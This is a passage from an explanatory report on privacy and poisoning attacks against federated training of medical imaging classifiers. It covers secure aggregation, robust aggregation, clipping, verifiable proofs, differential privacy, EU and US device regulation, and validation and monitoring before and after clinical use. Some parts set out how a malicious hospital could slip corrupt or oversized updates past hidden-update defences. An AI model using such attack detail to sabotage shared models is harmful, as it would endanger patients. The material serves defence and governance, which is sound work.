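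The reconstruction attack recovered only the rough outline of the head. Its images scored 0.16 on a similarity scale where identical images score 1, even though Raggio and colleagues made the attack easier by training on one slice at a time.

The membership attack starts with a server operator who already has a patient's MRI and CT scans. The operator calculates how those scans would change the model and compares the direction of that change with each centre's update. If one centre's update matches unusually well, the patient's scans were probably in that centre's training set. The attack distinguished patients whose scans were used in training from those whose scans weren't with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing.

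An attacker who already has a patient's scans learns nothing new about the patient's anatomy, but may learn where the patient was treated. This could matter if the scans had leaked from elsewhere without a name or hospital attached.

When Raggio and colleagues hid the individual updates from the server, the attack's AUCs fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at the four centres. They call these values near-random, but 0.23 is as far from chance (0.5) as 0.77, which an attacker would get by reversing every answer. The centre with the 0.23 had only 15 patients, so the low value is more likely to come from the small sample than from a remaining leak.

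### Secure aggregation

Raggio and colleagues hid the updates with secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates but no individual update. The German heart CT federation encrypted the connection, which keeps outsiders from reading the updates but still lets the server decrypt each one.

In secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B share the mask 10, B and C share 7, and A and C share 2.

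| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +10 + 2 | 15 |
| B | 5 | −10 + 7 | 2 |
| C | 4 | −7 − 2 | −5 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 15, 2 and −5. Every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is still 12, and the server divides it by three to get the average. If the federation weights hospitals by their number of images, each hospital multiplies its update by its image count before applying the masks.

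Masks this small would reveal something about the updates. Real protocols draw each mask at random from a large fixed range and let the numbers wrap around at the end, like the hours on a clock. With a range of 1,000, C's −5 becomes 995, and the total of 1,012 wraps around to 12. Every number in the range is equally likely to be chosen as a mask, so a masked update by itself reveals nothing.

If C loses its connection after A and B have sent their numbers, the masks they shared with C no longer cancel, and the server gets 17 instead of 8. To handle this, the usual protocols have each hospital give the others pieces of its secrets in advance. If enough hospitals remain, they can then help the server remove the leftover masks.

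Secure aggregation protects less in a small federation, because each hospital can subtract its own update from the total. With only two hospitals, that leaves the other hospital's update. The finished model can also leak information about its training images, and masking the updates does not prevent this.

Keeping updates secret adds little overhead for a few hospitals. Raggio and colleagues measured no extra computing or communication with four centres, and the quality of the artificial CT scans hardly changed. They used a version built into Flower, so a hospital federation would not have to write its own. Their experiment used real patients' scans, but it was a security test, not a working clinical service. The overhead grows with the number of sites, since six hospitals have 15 pairs and 50 hospitals have 1,225.

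### What the server can no longer check

Suppose hospital C sends an update of −200 instead of 4. With the range of 1,000, its masked number changes from 995 to 791, and the server reads the new total as −192. The total is clearly wrong, but 791 looks no more suspicious than 15 or 2, so the operator can't tell which hospital sent the bad update.

Robust aggregation rules fail for the same reason. The median of the real updates 3, 5 and 4 is 4, but the median of the masked numbers 15, 2 and 995 is 15, which is unrelated to the real updates. Krum, DOS and AlignIns also need to see individual updates. The operator can't solve this by comparing the same round's totals with and without one hospital, because totals of 12 and 8 would reveal that C's update was 4.

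Raggio and colleagues tested poisoning by replacing all the images at one centre with random noise and measuring the error of the artificial CT scans at the other centres. The errors below are in Hounsfield units, the scale of CT brightness on which air is −1,000 and water is 0.

| Situation | Centre A | Centre B | Centre D | Centre E (test only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning, averaging | 87 | 119 | 69 | 107 |
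| Centre C poisoned, averaging | 504 | 842 | 683 | 624 |
| Centre C poisoned, median | 89 | 118 | 99 | 124 |

Averaging made the model useless. With the median, the error stayed close to normal at A and B and was moderately higher at D and E. When the noise made up only 10% of the poisoned images, the median had no consistent advantage, perhaps because such small faults resemble ordinary differences between scanners.

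Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that a server needs to compute a median. Raggio and colleagues call the two defences complementary, but they tested them separately. Unless their four centres adopt a more complicated method, they have to choose between secure aggregation, which stopped the membership attack, and the median, which stopped the sabotage.

Casaletto and colleagues recommend three measures against poisoning: limiting each participant's contribution, inspecting each participant's updates, and looking for anomalies in the finished model. Keeping updates secret rules out only the inspection of updates, so hospitals can still test the shared model and search it for backdoors.

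A federation could also combine updates within small groups, so that the server sees only each group's total. If six hospitals form three pairs, the server can take the median of the three totals, which withstands one corrupt hospital. The operator could tell which pair sent the bad total, but not which hospital. This weakens privacy, because a hospital that learned its pair's total could subtract its own update to find its partner's.

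### Limiting how far one hospital can push

Clipping shortens any update longer than a fixed limit L. It works like centred clipping, but with the reference point at zero instead of the previous round's result.

With six equal sites, one site can then contribute at most L/6 to the average in each round, however extreme its original update was. If L is 0.30, that limit is 0.05.

The limit applies to each round separately, so a site's contributions add up. Over 100 rounds, a site that always pushes in the same direction can move the model by up to 5.0, more than 16 times the limit. The honest hospitals' updates will usually offset part of this movement, but not much of it if the attacker is planting a backdoor.

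A lower limit restrains attackers more but also shortens honest updates, especially from hospitals with unusual patients. Centred clipping reduces this problem. It could in principle work with secure aggregation, since every hospital can know the reference point and clip its own update.

Clipping takes almost no computation, but it is hard to enforce when the server can't see the updates. Each hospital then has to clip its own updates, and a malicious hospital can skip that step.

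### Proving that a hidden update obeys the limit

A hospital can prove that it has clipped its update without revealing it. It first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the number inside, and the hospital can't change it later. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use a common type called a Pedersen commitment:

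commitment = m · G + r · H

A commitment to a secret number m is m · G + r · H, where r is a random number that hides m, and G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. Commitments can be added together. If A, B and C commit to 3, 5 and 4 with random numbers 20, 31 and 9, their commitments add up to 12 · G + 60 · H. Anyone who learns the totals 12 and 60 can check that the server added correctly, without learning any single update.

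The hospital then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that the hidden numbers satisfy a condition, such as that the update's length is at most L, but reveals nothing else about them. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite an earlier system, RiseFL, that uses such proofs to check limits on each update.

The proofs take a lot of computation because a model has so many parameters. In Lesaignoux and colleagues' version, a hospital proves that every parameter lies within a range and that the whole update has the right length. For the 23-million-parameter network in the five-collection chest X-ray simulation, each hospital would need more than 23 million range checks in every round. Software can combine these checks into one short proof, but it still has to do the calculations. Lesaignoux and colleagues expect checking the proofs to be a significant burden when there are many sites.

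Such a proof limits the damage from extreme updates but doesn't check the images or their labels. A clinic that labels every melanoma as a mole can still train normally, clip its update correctly and produce a valid proof.

### Checking the server's work

Lesaignoux and colleagues designed their protocol for a different problem, a server that cheats. In each round it works as follows:

1. Each site scales its update to a standard length, publishes commitments to the result and to the original length, and sends the actual numbers to the server.
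2. The server adds up the scaled updates and measures how closely each one's direction agrees with the total.
3. It rejects updates whose agreement is below a threshold and averages the rest.
4. It publishes proofs that it measured, rejected and averaged correctly. Other hospitals can check these without learning anyone's update or which sites the server rejected.

This would help after a break-in like the one the FLARE dashboard flaw made possible, because an intruder who controlled the server and secretly altered the shared model could not produce a valid proof for it. But the server sees every update in full, so the protocol does not protect patients from a curious operator, a problem Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left out.

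The filter was tested with 20 or 30 simulated sites on handwritten characters, tweets and artificial data. Averaged over six kinds of attack, none of them a backdoor, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points with the filter, 2.8 with the median and 4.1 with Krum. The much simpler median protected the model about as well, so the advantage of the protocol is that others can verify the result.

The filter checks only an update's direction, and the server restores the original lengths before averaging. The protocol as described doesn't appear to limit those lengths, so a site could still send an update with an ordinary direction, claim that it was originally 100 times as long, and dominate the average.

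At the scale Lesaignoux and colleagues tested, producing and checking the proofs took minutes and required hundreds of megabytes. The work grows with the number of parameters times the number of sites. Each commitment takes at least 28 bytes, so for a 23-million-parameter network the commitments alone would be about 640 MB per hospital per round, seven times the size of an ordinary update. They argue that minutes or even hours would be acceptable in medical imaging, where collecting the scans takes far longer. But a federation that trains for 100 rounds would need this time and data 100 times over, unless it verified only some rounds.

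A simpler option is to keep a record of every update. In *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026) store a digital fingerprint of each update in a blockchain, a shared log that no participant can secretly rewrite. They report only limited overhead in tests on tabular breast cancer data. The log can help investigators establish who sent which update, but it doesn't show whether the sender had corrupted it.

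### Filtering encrypted updates

In principle, a server can run Krum or the median on encrypted or masked updates. According to Lesaignoux and colleagues, several systems combine secrecy with filters similar to Multi-Krum or with checks on the direction of updates. The main obstacle is that these rules compare numbers. An ordinary program runs only the steps that the result of a comparison requires, but a program working on hidden numbers must run the same steps whatever the result, because otherwise the steps would reveal it. Comparing every pair among six hospitals takes 15 comparisons per parameter, or 345 million per round for the 23-million-parameter network.

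Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but even simple addition can add a lot of overhead. *Balancing Privacy-Quality-Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (2026) reports that a configuration with this encryption sent about 130 MB, compared with about 20 MB for one without it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest encrypting only the most important layers, which they expect to be enough to stop reconstruction with negligible extra computation. This would reduce the overhead, but a filter could then check only the unencrypted part of each update.

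Protected hardware avoids most of this work. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that even the computer's administrator cannot read its contents. The hospitals send encrypted updates to a program inside the sealed area, which decrypts them, can run any kind of filter on them, and releases only the new shared model. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, which the hospitals can check before they send anything.

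Of these methods, only this one lets a federation use an ordinary median while hiding the updates from the operator. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite one such system, SEAR, but give no figures for its overhead and name no hospital that uses it. The hospitals also have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from processors of this kind.

### Adding noise

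Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one patient from a result, whatever method they use. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one patient's record, and any set of results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including a patient's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. With ε = 16, the factor is almost 9 million, so the formula guarantees very little, although particular attacks may still fail.

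In the usual method, the hospital's software calculates the change caused by each image separately, clips it, sums the clipped changes and adds random noise. This limits the influence of one patient's image, whereas the clipping described earlier limits the influence of a whole hospital.

Privacy protection can reduce measured performance on chest X-rays only slightly. *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025) divided 800 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 800 normal ones among four simulated sites. With ε = 16, 85.7% of the positive predictions were correct, 1.0% less than without protection. With the stronger guarantee of ε = 1, about 81% were correct, about five percentage points less than with ε = 16. The task was easy, with equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

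Hatamizadeh and colleagues' results were less encouraging. To hide the X-ray at their single-image site, they had to add noise about 25 times as large as almost any change in the site's update, which made the shared model less accurate. The method that clips each image separately also stopped the leak, but reduced accuracy even more. The sites with more images did not leak, so a federation could avoid much of this loss of accuracy by refusing sites with only a handful of images, but it would then have no formal guarantee against future attacks.

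Other tests also found a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), adding a fixed amount of noise at each site clearly harmed the model, while noise that adapted during training gave 5 to 7 points better accuracy for the same privacy. *Balancing Privacy-Quality-Efficiency* found that privacy budgets (ε) well above 100,000 did not stop the attacks it studied, while budgets below 1,000 significantly harmed learning. These budgets are far larger than those in the chest X-ray study. A suitable ε depends heavily on the data, the attack and the accounting method, so a coordinator can't just copy a value from another study.

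Noise may also hide the subtle signs that doctors most need a classifier to find. *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence* warns of this for brain tumours. The same problem seems likely with rare skin diseases, since a few images produce only a faint signal.

Differential privacy also slows training, because the software has to handle each example separately. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), which used patient records, training time roughly quadrupled, from 486 to 2,012 seconds.

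Secure aggregation can reduce the amount of noise needed to protect patients. If the server sees each hospital's update, each update needs enough noise to protect that hospital's patients, and the noise from all the hospitals adds up. If the server sees only the total, only the total needs that much noise, so each hospital can add less. With six hospitals, this reduces the noise in the total by a factor of √6, about 2.4. This works only if the hospitals add their shares. A malicious hospital can skip both the noise and the clipping, and the server's operator would not notice because the updates are hidden.

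## Legal duties and checks before and after clinical use

Defences during training can miss a corrupt update, so a diagnostic classifier also needs checks after training and before clinical use. EU and US law place most of the responsibility for these checks on the manufacturer, the company or institution that puts the product on the market under its own name. Neither seems to have specific rules for a hospital whose bad update damages a shared model, so the parties have to settle much of the question of who is responsible by contract.

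### Poisoning in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning.

The Act uses "model poisoning" more narrowly than researchers do, to mean manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", such as a network trained on everyday photographs and published for others to adapt. An update that a hospital computes during training is not obviously a pre-trained component. Article 15 probably covers altered updates anyway, because its list of threats is not exhaustive and high-risk systems must in general resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they perform.

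An intruder on a hospital's network is clearly an unauthorised third party, but a hospital that has joined the federation, or a technician with permission to edit labels, arguably isn't. Another paragraph of Article 15 partly fills this gap by requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people. This requirement covers errors such as a clinic's software coding melanomas as moles.

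The EU Artificial Intelligence Act deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that machine-learning research on robustness covers both. The separation is awkward for a federation because a hospital can send the same update by mistake or on purpose.

The Act comes closest to mentioning federated training in its preamble, which lists technology that brings the algorithm to the data as one way to protect privacy. The same passage says the data quality rules still apply. Article 15 does not cover aggregation rules, the number of sites or what a coordinator should do with an outlying update.

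### Which classifiers the Act covers, and from when

The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and Artificial Intelligence Board published non-binding answers to common questions about the Act (MDCG, 2025). Diagnostic software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine before sale. Software that helps doctors make a diagnosis normally falls into a device class that requires this examination, so a chest X-ray classifier sold to hospitals would be high-risk.

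According to the MDCG, a device that a hospital makes for its own use is not high-risk. EU device law grants this exemption only if the hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity. A federation seems unlikely to meet that condition when its coordinator sends one finished model to several independent hospitals.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the European Union's duties for high-risk medical devices to 2 August 2028. A system on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether new parameters alone count as such a change, which matters for a classifier that hospitals retrain every few months. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

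Until 2028, a classifier has to meet only the EU's general device rules. These require manufacturers to manage risks and keep software secure, but the MDCG notes that they do not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

The duties could still be reduced before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which duties it will limit because device law already gives equivalent protection. A proposal from December 2025 would also make device law the main framework for medical AI. The law firm Gleiss Lutz, in *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, notes that the 2026 amendment did not adopt this change, but negotiations on device law continue. According to a progress report by the Council of the EU, the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

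### US rules for security and planned changes

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security rules for medical devices that can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and supply a list of the device's software components. The list may not help with a flaw like the one in FLARE's dashboard, because a toolkit that hospitals use only to train the model may not be part of the finished device.

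The FDA's general cybersecurity guidance is final and recommends that manufacturers test a device's defences and work out how an attacker might reach it. Its most direct guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". The draft covers the whole life of an AI device and includes data poisoning among the threats to consider.

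The FDA put the final version of this guidance on its fiscal 2026 B-list, which covers documents it intends to publish as resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

Changing an authorised device can require a new application to the FDA, which would make frequent retraining impractical. A manufacturer can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

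The guidance on these plans is final, though accounts differ on the date. The law firm King & Spalding (2024) described it as final in December 2024, while Yoo (2025) dates the final version to 18 August 2025, presumably the date of a reissue.

A federation's plan might allow retraining on new images from the same six hospitals, provided that the model's performance on any diagnosis doesn't fall by more than a set amount. It would also need to cover changes in membership. A seventh hospital brings different patients and cameras, and losing a large hospital can reduce accuracy more than an attack does, as the loss of Barcelona did in Malkani's audit. The EU has no equivalent guidance yet, but the MDCG expects to base it on work by an international forum of device regulators.

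| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but applies to medical devices only from 2 August 2028 |
| MDCG answers on medical AI | Published June 2025, not binding |
| Revision of EU device law | Proposal under negotiation |
| US section 524B on device security | Law, in force |
| FDA guidance on cybersecurity | Final, not binding |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, not binding |
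| FDA guidance on the lifecycle of AI devices | Draft |

### Who answers for a poisoned model

The manufacturer is mainly responsible to regulators, even if it has never seen a training image. The AI Act requires training data to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, but does not require the manufacturer to hold the data. According to the MDCG, a manufacturer can use outside firms to verify data governance. An auditor could therefore visit each hospital and check a sample of labels without removing any images.

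The coordinator's legal role depends on what it does with the model. A university that runs the server and releases the classifier under its own name is the manufacturer. If the university hands the model to a company that sells it, the company is the manufacturer and the university is a supplier. The AI Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the manufacturer needs. Since the 2026 amendment, breaching this rule can lead to a fine.

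It is less clear whether a hospital that only contributes updates is also a supplier. The rule covers anyone who supplies a model, component, service or process for a high-risk system. An update could count as a component, and local training as a service, but the rule doesn't mention updates or local training. A careful manufacturer would still sign an agreement with every participating hospital.

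A hospital that retrains the shared model on its own patients' data might also unintentionally take on the manufacturer's duties, because the AI Act assigns them to whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system. The original manufacturer then has to supply documentation and explain known weaknesses, unless it has clearly ruled out such modifications.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient seeking compensation will have to show that the classifier was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If the manufacturer could prove which hospital sent the bad updates, it could then try to recover what it paid from that hospital.

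Data protection law spreads responsibility more widely. Casaletto and colleagues explain that hospitals which decide together how to use patients' data may be joint controllers. Each can then be liable for all the harm from a data breach unless it proves it was in no way responsible. This rule concerns the misuse of personal data, so it would not normally determine who is liable for a missed pneumonia diagnosis.

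American university hospitals face further uncertainty because many build models for their own use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for such models. He argues that the law should not treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

### What the contract should settle

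None of RACOON's listed contracts covers a site whose data damage the model. The most urgent addition is probably a requirement that hospitals report break-ins to the coordinator. Kelly and colleagues note that EU law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a data breach to the supervisory authority. An intruder who changes diagnostic labels has altered personal data, so this deadline would normally apply. But reporting to the authority does not warn the other hospitals, which may keep training with the corrupt updates.

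The contract could also set a deadline for installing security fixes, require each site to keep its training images and label versions for a fixed time, and allow the coordinator to suspend a site while somebody investigates. Suspension should not imply that the site did anything wrong. Security certificates are weaker protection. Kelly and colleagues warn that complying with a security framework does not necessarily make a hospital more secure.

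### Signatures and logs in the last training round

Suppose six hospitals have trained a chest X-ray classifier for 100 rounds and want to use it. There seems to be no published account of a federated chest X-ray classifier going through every stage from the end of training to clinical use, so the evidence for each check comes mostly from other federations and simulations.

Each hospital signs its update in every round. It uses a secret digital key to compute a signature from the update and the round number, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. This catches updates altered on the way, updates from impostors, and old updates sent again. It does not catch updates trained on wrong labels. An intruder who controls a hospital's training computer can probably also use the hospital's key to give a corrupt update a valid signature.

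The coordinator logs each update's digital fingerprint, the site's image count and weight, and the software version. Each hospital keeps a matching record of the images and labels it used. The logs let investigators match the start of a problem to a change at one site, such as new export software, but they don't prevent damage. With secure aggregation, the server's log contains only masked updates, so the hospitals' own records matter more.

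The coordinator also signs the finished model so that each hospital can confirm it received the version that passed the tests. The signature doesn't reveal tampering that occurred on the server before the coordinator signed.

### A test on images the coordinator controls

The coordinator then runs the new model and the previous one on a fixed set of X-rays. Several radiologists should have labelled these images, and no hospital should have trained on them. A public collection is convenient, but an attacker can download it too and make sure a corrupt model does well on it.

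Running both versions on the same images makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose the set includes 200 X-rays showing pneumonia, of which the old version finds 170 and the new one 160. The new version misses 12 that the old one found and finds 2 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

This test detects sabotage that lowers accuracy overall. If the coordinator scores each diagnosis separately, it also detects large losses on a single diagnosis. It can detect what Kelly and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some of its earlier ability as it learns from new data. The coordinator should compare the model's estimated risks with how often each diagnosis actually occurs, because flipped labels can distort the risks without changing the AUC.

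The test misses faults that affect only one hospital's patients or equipment, and faults in classifying diseases that have too few test images. It also misses backdoors, because the test images don't contain the trigger. Searching the finished model for triggers may find some backdoors.

### Tests at each hospital

Every hospital next tests the model on its own recent X-rays and reports only the scores. The tests can reveal a mismatch between the model and the local equipment, or a cut-off that doesn't suit the local patients. Each hospital should count missed cases as well as check the AUC, because at the new hospital the federated melanoma model had a higher AUC than the pooled one but missed more cancers.

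Site-by-site scores have already exposed bad data in the glioblastoma federation and in RACOON. They can also give a hospital a reason to keep its own model, for example at the one neonatal unit where the shared breathing-tube model was no more accurate than the unit's own.

Rare findings are the main difficulty in building a test set. If pneumothorax is as rare as in VinDr-CXR, a hospital would have to go through about 26,000 consecutive X-rays to collect 100 cases, so it should search its archive for cases. A doctor from outside the hospital should check the labels, because a site that trained on wrong labels may also have wrong labels in its test set.

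Checking many separate scores also produces false alarms. Comparing the old and new versions on seven diagnoses at each of six hospitals requires 42 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be about two false alarms on average even when nothing has changed. A drop at one hospital is therefore a reason to look at the images, but not enough to accuse anyone.

From August 2028, the manufacturer will also have to declare the classifier's accuracy in the instructions for use. Hospitals will be able to compare this figure with their own results, though Article 15 does not require separate figures for each hospital or diagnosis.

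### Running unseen beside radiologists

A model that passes can then run on every new X-ray for some weeks with its outputs hidden from the radiologists. Staff later compare the outputs with the radiologists' reports. In the EU, the rules on clinical investigations may apply if the manufacturer uses this period to gather evidence for approval.

Running the model on live cases while hiding its results from clinicians reveals problems that a test on stored files can miss, such as a scanner that sends images in the wrong format or software that attaches a result to the wrong patient. It also shows how many false alarms the radiologists would face each day.

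A short period gives little evidence of how well a model detects rare findings. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day has 6,000 after 30 days, and about 23 of them would show a pneumothorax at VinDr-CXR's rate. A model that detects 90% of cases would find about 21 and one that detects 80% would find about 19, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Backdoors are even harder to notice. If a natural feature that acts as a trigger appears in one X-ray in 10,000, it has a 45% chance of appearing in those 30 days, and staff would probably take the single wrong answer for an ordinary mistake. An artificial trigger will not appear until the attacker adds it. Radiologists don't see the model's answers during this period, so it also can't show how they will behave once they do, for example whether they will trust the model too much.

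### Monitoring in daily use

Once radiologists use the classifier, the hospital can track how often it reports each finding. Suppose the classifier normally reports fluid around the lungs in 80 of 1,000 X-rays a week, or 8%. With only chance variation, nearly all weekly counts will fall between about 54 and 106. If a new scanner raises the rate to 12%, the expected count in the first week is 120, which is outside that range.

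This kind of monitoring needs no labels and works well for sudden, widespread faults, but it misses a drop in accuracy on a rare disease. With about four cases of pneumothorax a week, a model that starts to miss half of them reports only two fewer a week. To catch that, a radiologist has to review a sample of X-rays, including some that the model classified as normal, without seeing its answers.

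The sample also protects later training. If radiologists see the classifier's answers while writing their reports, and a program then extracts labels from those reports, the classifier's mistakes can become labels for the next round. Article 15 requires manufacturers to guard against such feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release.

The AI Act also requires manufacturers to monitor high-risk systems after release. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on this, with a voluntary template for a monitoring plan.

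### Going back to an earlier version

If monitoring reveals a serious fault, each hospital should be able to restore the previous model within minutes. To do this, it must keep the old parameters with their matching cut-offs and image-processing software, because an old model with new cut-offs may behave differently from both versions. Staff should practise the switch and be ready to work without the classifier if no earlier version is safe.

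Returning to an earlier version of the model works well against a recent fault, such as a bad final round or a failed software update. It works less well against slow poisoning. If a backdoor has grown steadily over 50 rounds, returning to round 40 would still leave four-fifths of it. The coordinator has to use the logs to find when the faulty site's updates went wrong, return to a version from before that point, and retrain without that site's updates.

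Restoring a model doesn't correct diagnoses that doctors have already made with its help. Each report should therefore record which version of the classifier the radiologist used, so that the hospital can find the affected patients and have someone read their X-rays again.
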